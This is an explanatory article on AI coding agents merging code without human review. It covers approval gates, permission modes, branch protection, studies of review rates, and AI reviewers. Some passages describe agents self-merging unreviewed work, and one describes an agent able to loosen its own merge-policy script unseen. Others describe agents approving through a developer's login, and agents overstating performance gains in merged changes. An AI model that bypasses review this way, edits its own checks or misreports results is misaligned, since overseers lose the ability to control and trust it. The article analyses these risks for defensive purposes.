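# Letting AI agents merge code without human approval: the risks, the limits of rollback, and how accepted risk is recorded

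## What is a human approval gate?

A human approval gate is a point in software development where a change cannot proceed until a person approves it. Most software teams build and release their product from one shared line of code, called the main branch. Merging a change adds it to that branch. Merged changes tend to reach users eventually, so teams have usually wanted someone other than the author to read and approve a change before it is merged.

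An AI coding agent is a program built around a language model that can edit files, run commands and send its work to the team's server. Some teams now let agents write, approve and merge changes with no human reviewer. Whether that is wise depends partly on which approval they have removed. A person may have to give approval at at least five points: before the agent acts on a machine, before automated tests run, during code review, before the change merges, and before the new version goes out to users. A team that says it has "removed human approval" may have removed only one of these.

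A small code change shows where each gate is. A developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a checkout page that rounds sales tax incorrectly. The shop keeps its code on GitHub, a platform that hosts shared code.

### On the agent's machine

The agent edits a working copy, an ordinary folder of files taken from the shared code. A version control system, nearly always Git, keeps the history of those files in a store called a repository. Google's chapter on version control describes the usual routine as copying a repository, making edits, committing them locally, and then pushing the commits to another repository. A commit is a recorded revision of the files. In this case, the agent pushes its commits to the shop's repository on GitHub.

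Git does not define which copy of a project is the real one. Google explains that well-run projects set a policy that one branch in one repository is the source of truth, and work counts as done when it is there. Approval gates are also policies added on top of Git, so people can remove them.

The earliest gate is the coding tool's permission prompt. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If the person refuses an action, there is nothing to undo because it has not happened yet. But the person sees only one action at a time, so someone who approves an edit, then a test run, then another edit may not have looked at the finished change.

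Often there is no prompt. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode, where a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Most edits inside the working folder skip this review too. The classifier's default rules block the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, but they allow it to push to any ordinary branch of the repository in use, including the default branch. Whether the push succeeds then depends on the hosting platform's rules.

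OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on Codex, another coding agent. The sandbox limits what Codex is technically able to access, and the approval policy sets when it must ask for permission. In the usual preset, Codex reads, edits and runs commands inside its folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. A push would normally need approval because it uses the network, and a commit probably would too, because the default sandbox makes Git's own folder read-only. These requests go to the user by default, though the user can send eligible ones to a reviewer agent or turn the prompts off.

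The tax fix may well arrive on GitHub without a person having read it. That is less alarming if it arrives on a side branch, because the main branch is unchanged. GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, can push to only one branch. If someone called it in on an existing pull request, it pushes to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, it pushes to a new branch that GitHub creates for it. But the code is now on the server, where everyone with access to the repository can read it, including any password the agent left in a file. Deleting the work on the agent's machine no longer removes it from the server.

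### The pull request and its tests

Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal on the hosting platform to merge one branch into another. GitLab calls this a "merge request". According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, it gives reviewers the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated tests, and the diff, a comparison of the old files with the new ones, all in one place. An author can also open a pull request as a draft, which GitHub will not merge until someone marks it ready.

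The head commit is the latest revision on the pull request's branch, so it changes with each push. If a reviewer leaves a comment and the agent pushes a correction, the new head commit is one that nobody has read and no test has run on. GitHub also keeps a simulated merge, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as what the repository would look like if the merge happened right now. Tests can run on this simulated merge as well as on the branch itself.

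There may be another gate before the tests run, because running a test means running the code. The automated jobs that do this (GitHub calls them workflows) can hold tokens and passwords for other systems. A change can also alter the workflow itself, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to be especially alert to edits in the folder where workflow files are stored. So by default, GitHub treats its agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, and workflows wait until a person with write access (the right to push to the repository) clicks a button to run them.

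The wait slows the agent down, because it cannot find out whether its fix passes the tests until someone clicks to approve the run. For this reason, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets a repository's administrators remove the click. Removing it gives up a narrow protection, since the click can keep unread code from running with the company's credentials. A person who approves the test run is not approving the fix, and may be comfortable running the tests on a change that gets the tax wrong in a new way.

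Branch protection is the set of rules that the hosting platform enforces on what may enter a branch, and it determines whether test results can block a merge. One such rule is the required check, an automated test run that must pass before the platform allows a merge. A required check is a gate, but it doesn't involve human approval. If the shop has no test for rounding, the tax fix passes even if it rounds incorrectly.

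A required check also counts as passed if it was skipped or returned a neutral result, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Any person or program with write access can set a check's state, unless the team has named the one app whose result it will accept. A team can also let a branch merge without first bringing it up to date with the main branch, so two changes that each passed their tests can break when combined. Private repositories on GitHub's free plan have no protected branches, so a small company with closed code needs a paid subscription to use any rules of this kind.

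### The review

By human approval, people usually mean review approval. Branch protection can require a set number of approving reviews before a merge. The reviewer reads the diff, then approves it or requests changes. Refusing approval can keep a bad change out of the main branch and the product. But the review comes after the push and the test run, so it can't stop either from leaking a password.

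On a pull request from Copilot, GitHub does not count the approval of the developer who asked for the work, just as it does not let human authors approve their own pull requests. Otherwise, one person and an agent could satisfy a rule meant to bring in a second person. So at the shop, a colleague has to review the tax fix.

An approval gate can also require review by specific people, called code owners. A file in the repository lists the people or teams responsible for given files, and the platform requests their review whenever a pull request changes those files. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, their approval is required for merging only if the team has turned that rule on, and then one owner's approval is enough. The file that lists the owners needs an owner too, or people with write access can change the list without any owner's approval.

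An approval should apply to the head commit, but by default nothing guarantees that it does. GitHub records the diff at the time of approval, and a team can turn on a setting that dismisses the approval if the diff later changes. Without that setting, a reviewer can approve two changed lines, the agent can push twenty more, and the approval still stands. A milder setting requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who pushed it. GitHub describes this as a compromise for complicated pull requests, and calls dismissal the safer choice for teams worried about unapproved content being added to approved work.

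By default, the restrictions in a branch protection rule do not apply to repository administrators, so they can merge code without the required review. A team can turn on another setting to apply the restrictions to administrators too.

### Merge and release

After the checks pass and a reviewer approves the change, somebody still has to merge it. When a person does this by hand, the merge is another approval gate, though a weak one. The change already meets the platform's requirements, but the developer may know that the shop's big sale starts in an hour and put off merging the tax change until tomorrow. Copilot cloud agent cannot merge its own draft pull requests, because GitHub leaves both the review and the merge to a human.

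Auto-merge is a platform function that merges a pull request as soon as its set conditions are met. According to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, anyone with write access can turn it on for a given pull request once the repository allows it. GitHub turns it off if someone without write access then pushes to the branch, but leaves it on if the push comes from someone with write access. If approvals also survive new commits, unreviewed code can be merged. For example, a colleague approves the tax fix in the morning, someone with write access pushes another commit at noon, and the pull request merges a few minutes later when the tests pass, without anyone having reviewed the noon commit.

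After the merge, the fix is part of the main branch. Developers and agents who update their copies receive it and build on it, whether or not it has reached customers.

The release gate comes before deployment, the step that puts a version of the product into service. A team can define an environment, a named target such as the live shop, and require approval before any job may deploy to it. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the team can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one needs to approve. The team can bar whoever started a deployment from approving it, and the job can't access the environment's passwords until a reviewer approves it. Administrators can bypass this gate too, unless the team forbids it.

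If the reviewer rejects the tax fix here, the deployment fails and the shop keeps running the old version. But the fix stays in the main branch, and the next release will include it unless someone removes it. Many teams can't use this GitHub gate. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, required reviewers aren't available for private repositories on the Free, Pro and Team plans. A company on one of those plans that wants a person to approve releases has to arrange it some other way. If it hasn't, the merge may be the last point at which anyone has to approve the change.

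### Who approves, and who merges

Approving and merging are separate acts, and talk of "automatic merging" tends to run them together. Three quite different arrangements go by that name.

In the oldest arrangement, a person approves the change and a machine merges it. GitHub's *Pull request auto-merge is now generally available* (2021) presented this as a way to avoid waiting for slow tests just to click a button. The human gate is intact as long as the approval covers the head commit, and the machine controls only when the merge happens.

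In another, an AI system approves and a machine merges. Copilot can review code as well as write it, and each review includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. On its own, that assessment doesn't affect whether the merge rules are met. But a team can now let Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is in public preview and off by default, and a new push cancels Copilot's approval just as it would a person's. With the option on, the shop could keep its rule of one required approval, and the tax fix could satisfy it without any colleague opening the pull request.

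Code can also reach the main branch without anyone's approval. The team may require passing tests but no reviews, so auto-merge waits only for the tests. It may have no branch protection, so an agent with write access can push straight to the main branch without opening a pull request. Or the team may have rules, but they may be bypassed through an administrator's account.

An unreviewed merge is one that no person reviewed, whether an AI system approved the change or nobody did. A self-merge is one carried out by the agent, or group of agents, that wrote the change. A merge is often both, but not always. An agent with the necessary permissions can merge its own work after a person has read and approved it, which is a reviewed self-merge. If no rule on the branch requires a review, a developer can also merge an agent's change without reading it, and that merge is unreviewed even though it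 is recorded under the developer's name.

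## How can an AI agent merge its own change, and how often does it?

Teams let agents merge partly because agents write code faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests, so they could see how review changed as the number of pull requests grew.

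Developers started using the AI tools at different times. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use reached by April 2026, had raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times what it was before. Average output rose more, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, because it includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

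Reviewers couldn't keep up because the company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also left written comments on fewer pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without a comment held at about half. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

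Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests from the same month. So the overload seems to have reduced review of all code, including code that people wrote themselves.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet. The study also covered only one company, which had no limit on its spending on AI tools. The review figures are simple trends over time, so they can't show that AI use alone caused the decline.

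### The routes to the main branch

An agent can merge its own change if its credentials let it write to the main branch and no platform rule blocks the merge. The simplest way is to push directly to an unprotected main branch without opening a pull request.

In *AI Agent Governance*, Mikhalev (2026) describes working this way. He maintains more than a hundred public repositories alone, with help from agents. In thirty days, their main branches received 3,380 commits, 3,072 of them under his name, and agents wrote most of those. His branch rules block only deletion and force-pushes, which overwrite a branch's history. He doesn't require review because he has no second person to do it. He also doesn't want to maintain a list of required checks in every repository, because renaming a test job would block all merges there until someone corrected the rule.

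An agent can also use auto-merge to merge its own change if the team requires no approvals. Auto-merge waits only for the reviews and checks that the team has marked as required, according to GitHub's documentation. Suppose the online shop requires one approval but has never marked its tests as required. Auto-merge will wait for the approval, then merge the tax fix even if the tests have failed.

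GitHub's command-line tool has a merge command with an "auto" option, which agents and scripts can use. On 18 October 2026, Mikhalev ran it in a private repository with no branch rules and one optional check that always failed. The command merged the pull request two seconds later without turning auto-merge on, because GitHub counts a pull request with a failed optional check as mergeable. When he made the check required and tried again, the command turned auto-merge on instead of merging immediately.

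He had taken the command from GitHub's instructions for Dependabot, a bot that opens pull requests to update a project's outside packages. The instructions include a note that teams that test their pull requests should make the checks required on the target branch. If a team copies the command but misses the note, its pull requests merge whether or not the tests pass.

Dependabot is also a precedent, because it was proposing changes long before today's agents. *No Auto Merge* (2021), a page on a personal website, reproduces what appears to be a reply from GitHub's support staff. The reply rules out auto-merge in Dependabot for the foreseeable future because a malicious package could spread quickly through many projects. The next month, GitHub released auto-merge for pull requests in general, and its documentation now shows how to use it on Dependabot's pull requests. In January 2026, GitHub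 (2026) retired Dependabot's own merge commands and directed users to the platform's ordinary merge functions. Protection against this risk now depends mostly on each team's branch rules.

Dependabot now waits before proposing a newly released version, so that others have time to catch a malicious one, and GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* still recommends reviewing updates before merging them. Some teams have written their own conditions for automatic merging. The British government's *govuk-dependabot-merger* approves and merges certain updates once a day for repositories that opt in. It avoids merging when the main test workflow has failed, and it doesn't run on weekends or public holidays.

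A team can also write a script that merges an agent's changes when they meet set conditions. *Autonomous PR Management* (Bob, 2026) describes one. Bob is an agent that opens 20 to 40 pull requests a month, too many for Erik, the developer it works with, to read. Every ten minutes, the script merges and logs any pull requests that meet a written policy. The tests must pass, the AI reviewer Greptile must have no unresolved comments, and every changed file must belong to an approved category, such as tests, task records or internal scripts. Erik still reviews changes to security, test configuration and the files that contain the agent's own instructions.

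The first change to go through the whole process took about 45 minutes from push to merge. It edited a script in the same folder as the one that checks eligibility. The policy allows the agent to merge changes to "internal tooling" but not to "bot configuration", and the checking script could reasonably count as either. If it counts as tooling, the agent could loosen its own merge conditions without Erik seeing the change. The conditions are also enforced by that script rather than by GitHub's branch rules, so the credentials that let the script merge would presumably let the agent merge without running it.

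An agent may also use a person's login. GitHub then applies that person's permissions and records the action under their name. A rule against approving one's own pull request offers little protection if the agent opens the pull request from its own account and approves it from a developer's. At Bashi AI, for example, approvals went through a person's account. If the login belongs to an administrator, the agent may also be able to override the branch rules.

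### What Copilot may and may not do

According to GitHub, its Copilot cloud agent cannot merge or approve a pull request, mark its own drafts as ready for review, or run Git commands directly. Another company's agent working in the same repository may have much broader credentials.

GitHub relaxed two of the human steps around Copilot in 2026. In March, it made the manual click that starts Copilot's test workflows optional. Since 1 September, approvals from Copilot's code reviewer can count toward required approvals.

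These approvals are off by default, and GitHub lets administrators control them at three levels. The administrators of an enterprise account, which can contain many organisations, can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation can turn them on or off for all its repositories, enable them for some, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators. Within a repository, administrators can also choose the file paths where Copilot may approve changes. The shop could let Copilot approve changes to help pages and keep a human reviewer for the checkout code.

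If a later push cancels Copilot's approval, a developer can get a new approval by asking Copilot for another review, so the added commits may also merge without a person reading them.

Copilot can now fully review pull requests from its own cloud agent. Those pull requests used to get only a limited automatic review. GitHub has not said in either announcement whether Copilot's approval can count on a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it can, a developer could mark the tax fix as ready, turn on auto-merge and leave the rest to Copilot and the tests. A person would then have started the merge without anyone having read the code.

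### How common unreviewed merges are

Published figures for agents' pull requests range from a fraction of one percent to more than 80%, largely because they measure different things. The lowest and highest figures come from nearly the same data, AIDev, a collection of about 33,600 agent pull requests from popular GitHub projects.

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) looked at which account carried out each merge among the 29,585 pull requests that had a recorded outcome, nearly all from the middle of 2025. They classed an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or if its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude". These accounts carried out 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. A person had completed a review before 33 of those 54 merges.

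The other 21 had no recorded review before the merge. Chung and Hassan treat these 21, or 0.07% of all the pull requests they studied, as an upper limit on how often an agent had real authority to merge. They think the true number may well be lower, because a person could have set up auto-merge in advance and the log would look the same. But the limit covers only accounts that look like bots. If an agent merged through a developer's login, the study counted the merge as human, so the true number could also be higher.

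Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, asked instead whether anyone had visibly reviewed each pull request, merged or not. Of 33,596 pull requests from agents, 61.4% had no recorded review and nearly 23% had reviews only from AI agents. A person took part in 15.9%.

That low figure probably understates human review. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though someone may have read and silently approved it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, silent approvals covered about half of all pull requests, so the undercount could be large.

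Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories. People visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. Many of these projects apparently worked without visible human review before they started using agents. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. A count of human comments therefore overstates how much people were evaluating the agents' code.

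Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that 44.3% of 230 merged pull requests produced by agents between 7 May and 5 June 2026 had no human reviewer other than the author. The sample included only public repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 87.5% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code, but the ranking is uncertain because the six agents averaged fewer than 40 pull requests each.

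Amplifying infers from a high merge rate and a low review rate that the agent merges its own work, but a developer may have clicked the merge button, perhaps after reading the code. When an agent opens a pull request under a developer's name, GitHub treats the developer as the author, and Amplifying's count excludes the author's own reviews. This could explain some of the gap between tools that use their own account and tools that use the developer's.

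Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found in *On Autopilot?* that 79.0% of the merged pull requests people made with AI agents had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors with little ownership of the code also got their AI-assisted changes accepted faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did, while the reverse was true for pull requests written without AI. The lighter scrutiny of low-ownership contributors is more worrying than the overall percentage, because a newcomer is less likely to notice when an agent has misunderstood the project.

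Larger organisations review more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and counts a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it. The review rate was about 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with one. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people account for it. Among the study's "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't fully explain why it is low.

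Companies' own figures fall between these extremes. Vercel has put the share merged without a human reviewer at 58%, and Intercom at 19%.

Open projects seem to be becoming more careful. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025. By February 2026 the share had fallen to 13%. This share counts small and large repositories equally, and a repository no longer counts toward it after reviewing a single agent pull request. At the company in He and colleagues' study, human review was falling over much the same period. The two trends can both be real, since a project that once reviewed nothing may start checking some changes while a company that reviewed nearly everything runs out of reviewers.

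### Who merged the change, and who decided

None of these studies can reliably identify who decided to merge a change. The log on a pull request records the account that carried out the merge. Suppose a manager at the shop sets up automatic merging in January, and a bot merges the tax fix overnight in June. The log shows the bot's account, but the manager made the decision in January, for a whole class of changes, and never saw this one. The log may also show a developer's account when an agent used that developer's login to run the merge.

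Chung and Hassan argue that telling these cases apart requires a repository's protection rules and its bots' permissions as well as its merge history. Outside researchers usually can't get the protection rules, because GitHub's API provides them only to users with administrative access. A team can look up its own rules, but if its agents share logins with its developers, it will also need the agents' session logs to tell which merges the developers made themselves.

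## What does human review catch, and can an AI reviewer replace it?

A code reviewer may find a defect, confirm that the team wanted the change, learn how the code works, and become accountable for approving it. A colleague reviewing the online shop's tax fix might notice that refunds now round the wrong way, or ask whether the accountant agreed to the new rule. They will also know where to look the next time the checkout page breaks. If the tax office complains, the shop can ask that colleague why they approved the change.

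Code review may be worse at finding bugs, its usual justification, than people assume. According to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of review at Microsoft found that finding defects was a main reason for doing reviews, but most comments were about style, small improvements and the author's intent. Two years later, Czerwonka and colleagues published "Code reviews do not find bugs", also about Microsoft. Monperrus says they meant deep logic errors, and that they thought review did more to spread knowledge and keep code maintainable.

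Newer data is consistent with this. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations attached to particular lines of code. About a fifth of the human reviewers' conversations contained suggested code, compared with 57% of the AI reviewers'. People may be using their other conversations to ask questions and explain things, though a comment can also point out a bug without including code to fix it.

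Many developers also check whether an agent has built what they asked for. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 63% of 203 respondents said they compared an agent's output with the requirements and 56% said they inspected the diff.

Review also helps the team understand the code, which probably matters more when an agent wrote it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the work without an agent. If the developer who asked for a change doesn't understand it, review may be the only time anyone on the team learns how it works.

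### How well people check an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people catch a coding agent's mistakes. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to complete with an agent, and controlled what the agent wrote. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automated checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. They had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

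In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

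Participants were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. So an approval given in good faith can be weak evidence that the code is correct. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though presumably some of the extra time was spent making the repair.

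A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the drop may be partly chance. If the drop is real, people reviewing an agent that usually gets things right may not stay careful enough to catch its hidden defects.

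The 39% figure is not an estimate of the share of real defects that code review catches. The exercises were short, and participants were checking work they had requested themselves, whereas a colleague reviewing the tax fix would be new to the change but know the shop's code. The fix rate also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people.

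Working developers report similar trouble. In the *From Delegation to Action Approval* survey, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Many human approvals at Vercel had no comment. Those reviewers may have only glanced at the code, or they may have read it carefully and found nothing.

### Merge rates and revert rates

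*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests reviewed only by people with those reviewed only by AI tools. It started with 3,109 pull requests from AIDev, the collection of agents' work that Duma and colleagues also used, but limited the comparison to those with review comments and no formal approval or request for changes. In this group, 804 of the 1,176 pull requests with only human reviewers were merged (68.37%), compared with 127 of the 281 with only AI reviewers (45.20%). The study concludes that AI reviewers cannot effectively replace people.

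That conclusion doesn't follow, because a merge rate does not measure the quality of review. A good reviewer who stops bad changes will have a lower merge rate than a careless one who lets everything through. The AI tools in this data could only comment, so somebody else decided what to merge. A pull request with no human comments may be one that no maintainer cared about. Such neglect could explain why 20% of pull requests in the AI-only group were still open, compared with 10% in the human-only group.

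Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame noisy comments. In 59 of the 98 AI-only pull requests that closed without merging, 30% or less of the comments contained words linked to important problems, such as crashes and security holes. But they didn't make the same count for merged pull requests, where the comments may have been just as noisy. The most frequent "AI reviewer" among the 98 was GitHub's security scanner, so the result isn't only about language models reading code.

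Merged code can also fail to work as claimed. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 merged changes in which agents claimed to have made software faster. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for delivering the improvement, three improved less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or got worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs the tests did not cover. In one case from their wider collection, a maintainer merged a claimed 85-fold speed-up about an hour after the agent proposed it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. Acceptance rates rose from 31–37% to 70% as the agent's record in the repository improved.

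Reverts are a somewhat better sign of trouble, because a revert means somebody decided to undo a merged change. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared how often merged pull requests from five agents and from people were reverted within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were too close to the human rate to tell apart.

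These rates are rough. For each pull request, Kraishan searched the commit messages for the most-changed file for mentions of a revert. This method misses bad code that somebody rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it could count reverts of other changes to the same file. The data ends in July 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents teams use now.

The data also can't show whether review prevented reverts, because the review records cover only the agents' pull requests. Among the agents, Codex had the smallest share of pull requests with recorded reviews (5.4%) and the lowest revert rate. Copilot had the largest share (51.2%), and its revert rate was about the same as people's. These figures don't show that review is useless, because people may have given Codex easier tasks or read its code before the pull request was opened.

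### How AI reviewers work

Anthropic sells an AI reviewer called Code Review. According to its documentation (*Code Review*), several agents read the change and the surrounding code, each looking for a different kind of problem. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves, to remove false alarms. The system drops duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines.

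By default, the AI reviewer looks for bugs that would break the product and does not comment on missing tests. It therefore might not flag that the shop's rounding is untested, unless the team asks for such comments in an instruction file.

Code Review never approves or blocks a pull request. It reports to GitHub through a check that always ends as neutral, even if the review crashes or times out. GitHub counts a neutral result as a pass, so requiring this check would not stop a merge even when the reviewer has found a serious bug. A team that wants to block such merges has to write its own check that reads the findings.

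Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of the company's pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%, and that its engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication, and the engineer later said they would not have caught it. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. None of these figures measures how many bugs the tool missed, and engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it as incorrect.

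The system in Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) has more power because it can approve changes and block merges. Up to seven specialist agents review security, performance, documentation and other areas. A coordinating agent removes duplicate and weak findings, and reads the source code when unsure. It approves a change with some warnings if none threatens the live product, and withdraws an earlier approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk. Any critical finding blocks the merge. Cloudflare says it deliberately biased these rules towards approval.

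An edit of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general reviewer and the coordinator, while any change to a file that looks security-related gets the full set of reviewers. The system removes lock files, which record the exact versions of outside packages, before the agents read a change, so some other control has to catch a malicious version that appears only in a lock file.

Cloudflare reports 131,246 reviews on 48,095 merge requests between 10 March and 9 April 2026, with a median time of 3 minutes 39 seconds and an average cost of $1.19. Engineers forced an approval by commenting "break glass" 288 times, or on 0.6% of merge requests. This override rate, which the company is proud of, isn't an error rate, because engineers can also reply "won't fix" to a finding, which the system treats as resolved, and nobody needs to override an approval that lets a bug through.

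Cloudflare does not yet consider its AI reviewers a replacement for human review. It says they struggle to judge whether a change suits the long-term design, whether it will break other systems that depend on the changed code, and whether it contains bugs that appear only with particular timing.

Independent research has found that AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judged correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported some that did not exist. People working with a model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone. This is a reason to use people and models together,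 although the models in that study are now old.

### The case for ending human review

Monperrus goes further than either company, arguing that agents should take over most code review and that having agents write code while people must review it is a dead end. He says that people approve code when it looks right and the tests pass, and that agents produce more code than people can read.

Participants in Dissanayake's study missed most of the hidden defects, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Neither finding shows that an AI reviewer would catch the defects that people miss.

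Monperrus relies on existing research for that rather than a new experiment. He notes that the best agents resolve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub. But those tasks give the agent a known problem, so they don't test whether it can notice one that nobody has reported, as a reviewer must. The studies he cites on the general quality of AI review comments date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about current tools.

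Monperrus also describes agent reviews as "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", but Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had the same model review the same material in separate sessions. Only about 52% of the errors found by either of two sessions were found by both, which suggests that agent reviews aren't deterministic either. Monperrus may still be right that AI review is cheaper, since $25 probably buys less than an hour of an engineer's time.

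His proposal is also narrower than his title suggests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. For routine work, a person would step in if the reviewing agent reported uncertainty or the change crossed a set risk threshold. This depends on agents detecting their own uncertainty, and he concedes that a language model may silently approve something a person would have questioned.

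The other jobs of review are harder to hand over to AI. Monperrus suggests that agents can spread knowledge by writing explanations when a change merges, but nobody has to read them. He accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation and need pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

He also accepts that an automated approval leaves nobody clearly accountable if the change causes harm. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that open-source projects' policies generally allow AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. But Dissanayake and colleagues argue that someone can keep formal responsibility for code without understanding it well enough to exercise that responsibility.

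### Do AI authors and reviewers miss the same bugs?

Monperrus wants an independent agent to review the code. If the same model writes and reviews it, the model may overlook the mistakes it tends to make. He raises this problem for security bugs and proposes specialised security models as reviewers. More generally, he suggests that several agents, perhaps based on different models, should have to agree before a change is merged.

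A model can be a useful second check on its own code, because it can recognise many of its own mistakes when asked to look for them. For *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that they had formally proved to be vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to check it for security problems. The models identified 70 of them (78.7%) as vulnerable. All 89 pieces were vulnerable, so the test didn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag safe code.

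*Bias in the Loop* (2026) found no consistent tendency for a model to be more lenient towards code it believes is its own. Leniency increased slightly on some programming tasks and stayed the same or decreased on others.

Song tested more directly whether a different model helps, using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

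This is one single-author preprint. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Song excluded one set of same-model reviews because he could not confirm that the records were unedited, and the other same-model records lack the raw output.

Different models seem to make somewhat different mistakes. In the same experiment, the findings of two reviews overlapped by 37% to 46% when they came from different models and by 52% when they came from the same model. But Song also cites a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more similar errors. Using another company's model as a reviewer probably makes it less likely that the author and reviewer miss the same problems, but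 it may help less as models improve.

Shared blind spots can also affect the research. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong. In part of the study, two Claude 5.5 models judged whether each review had named the actual defect. No person checked those judgements, and the two models could have agreed on a wrong answer.

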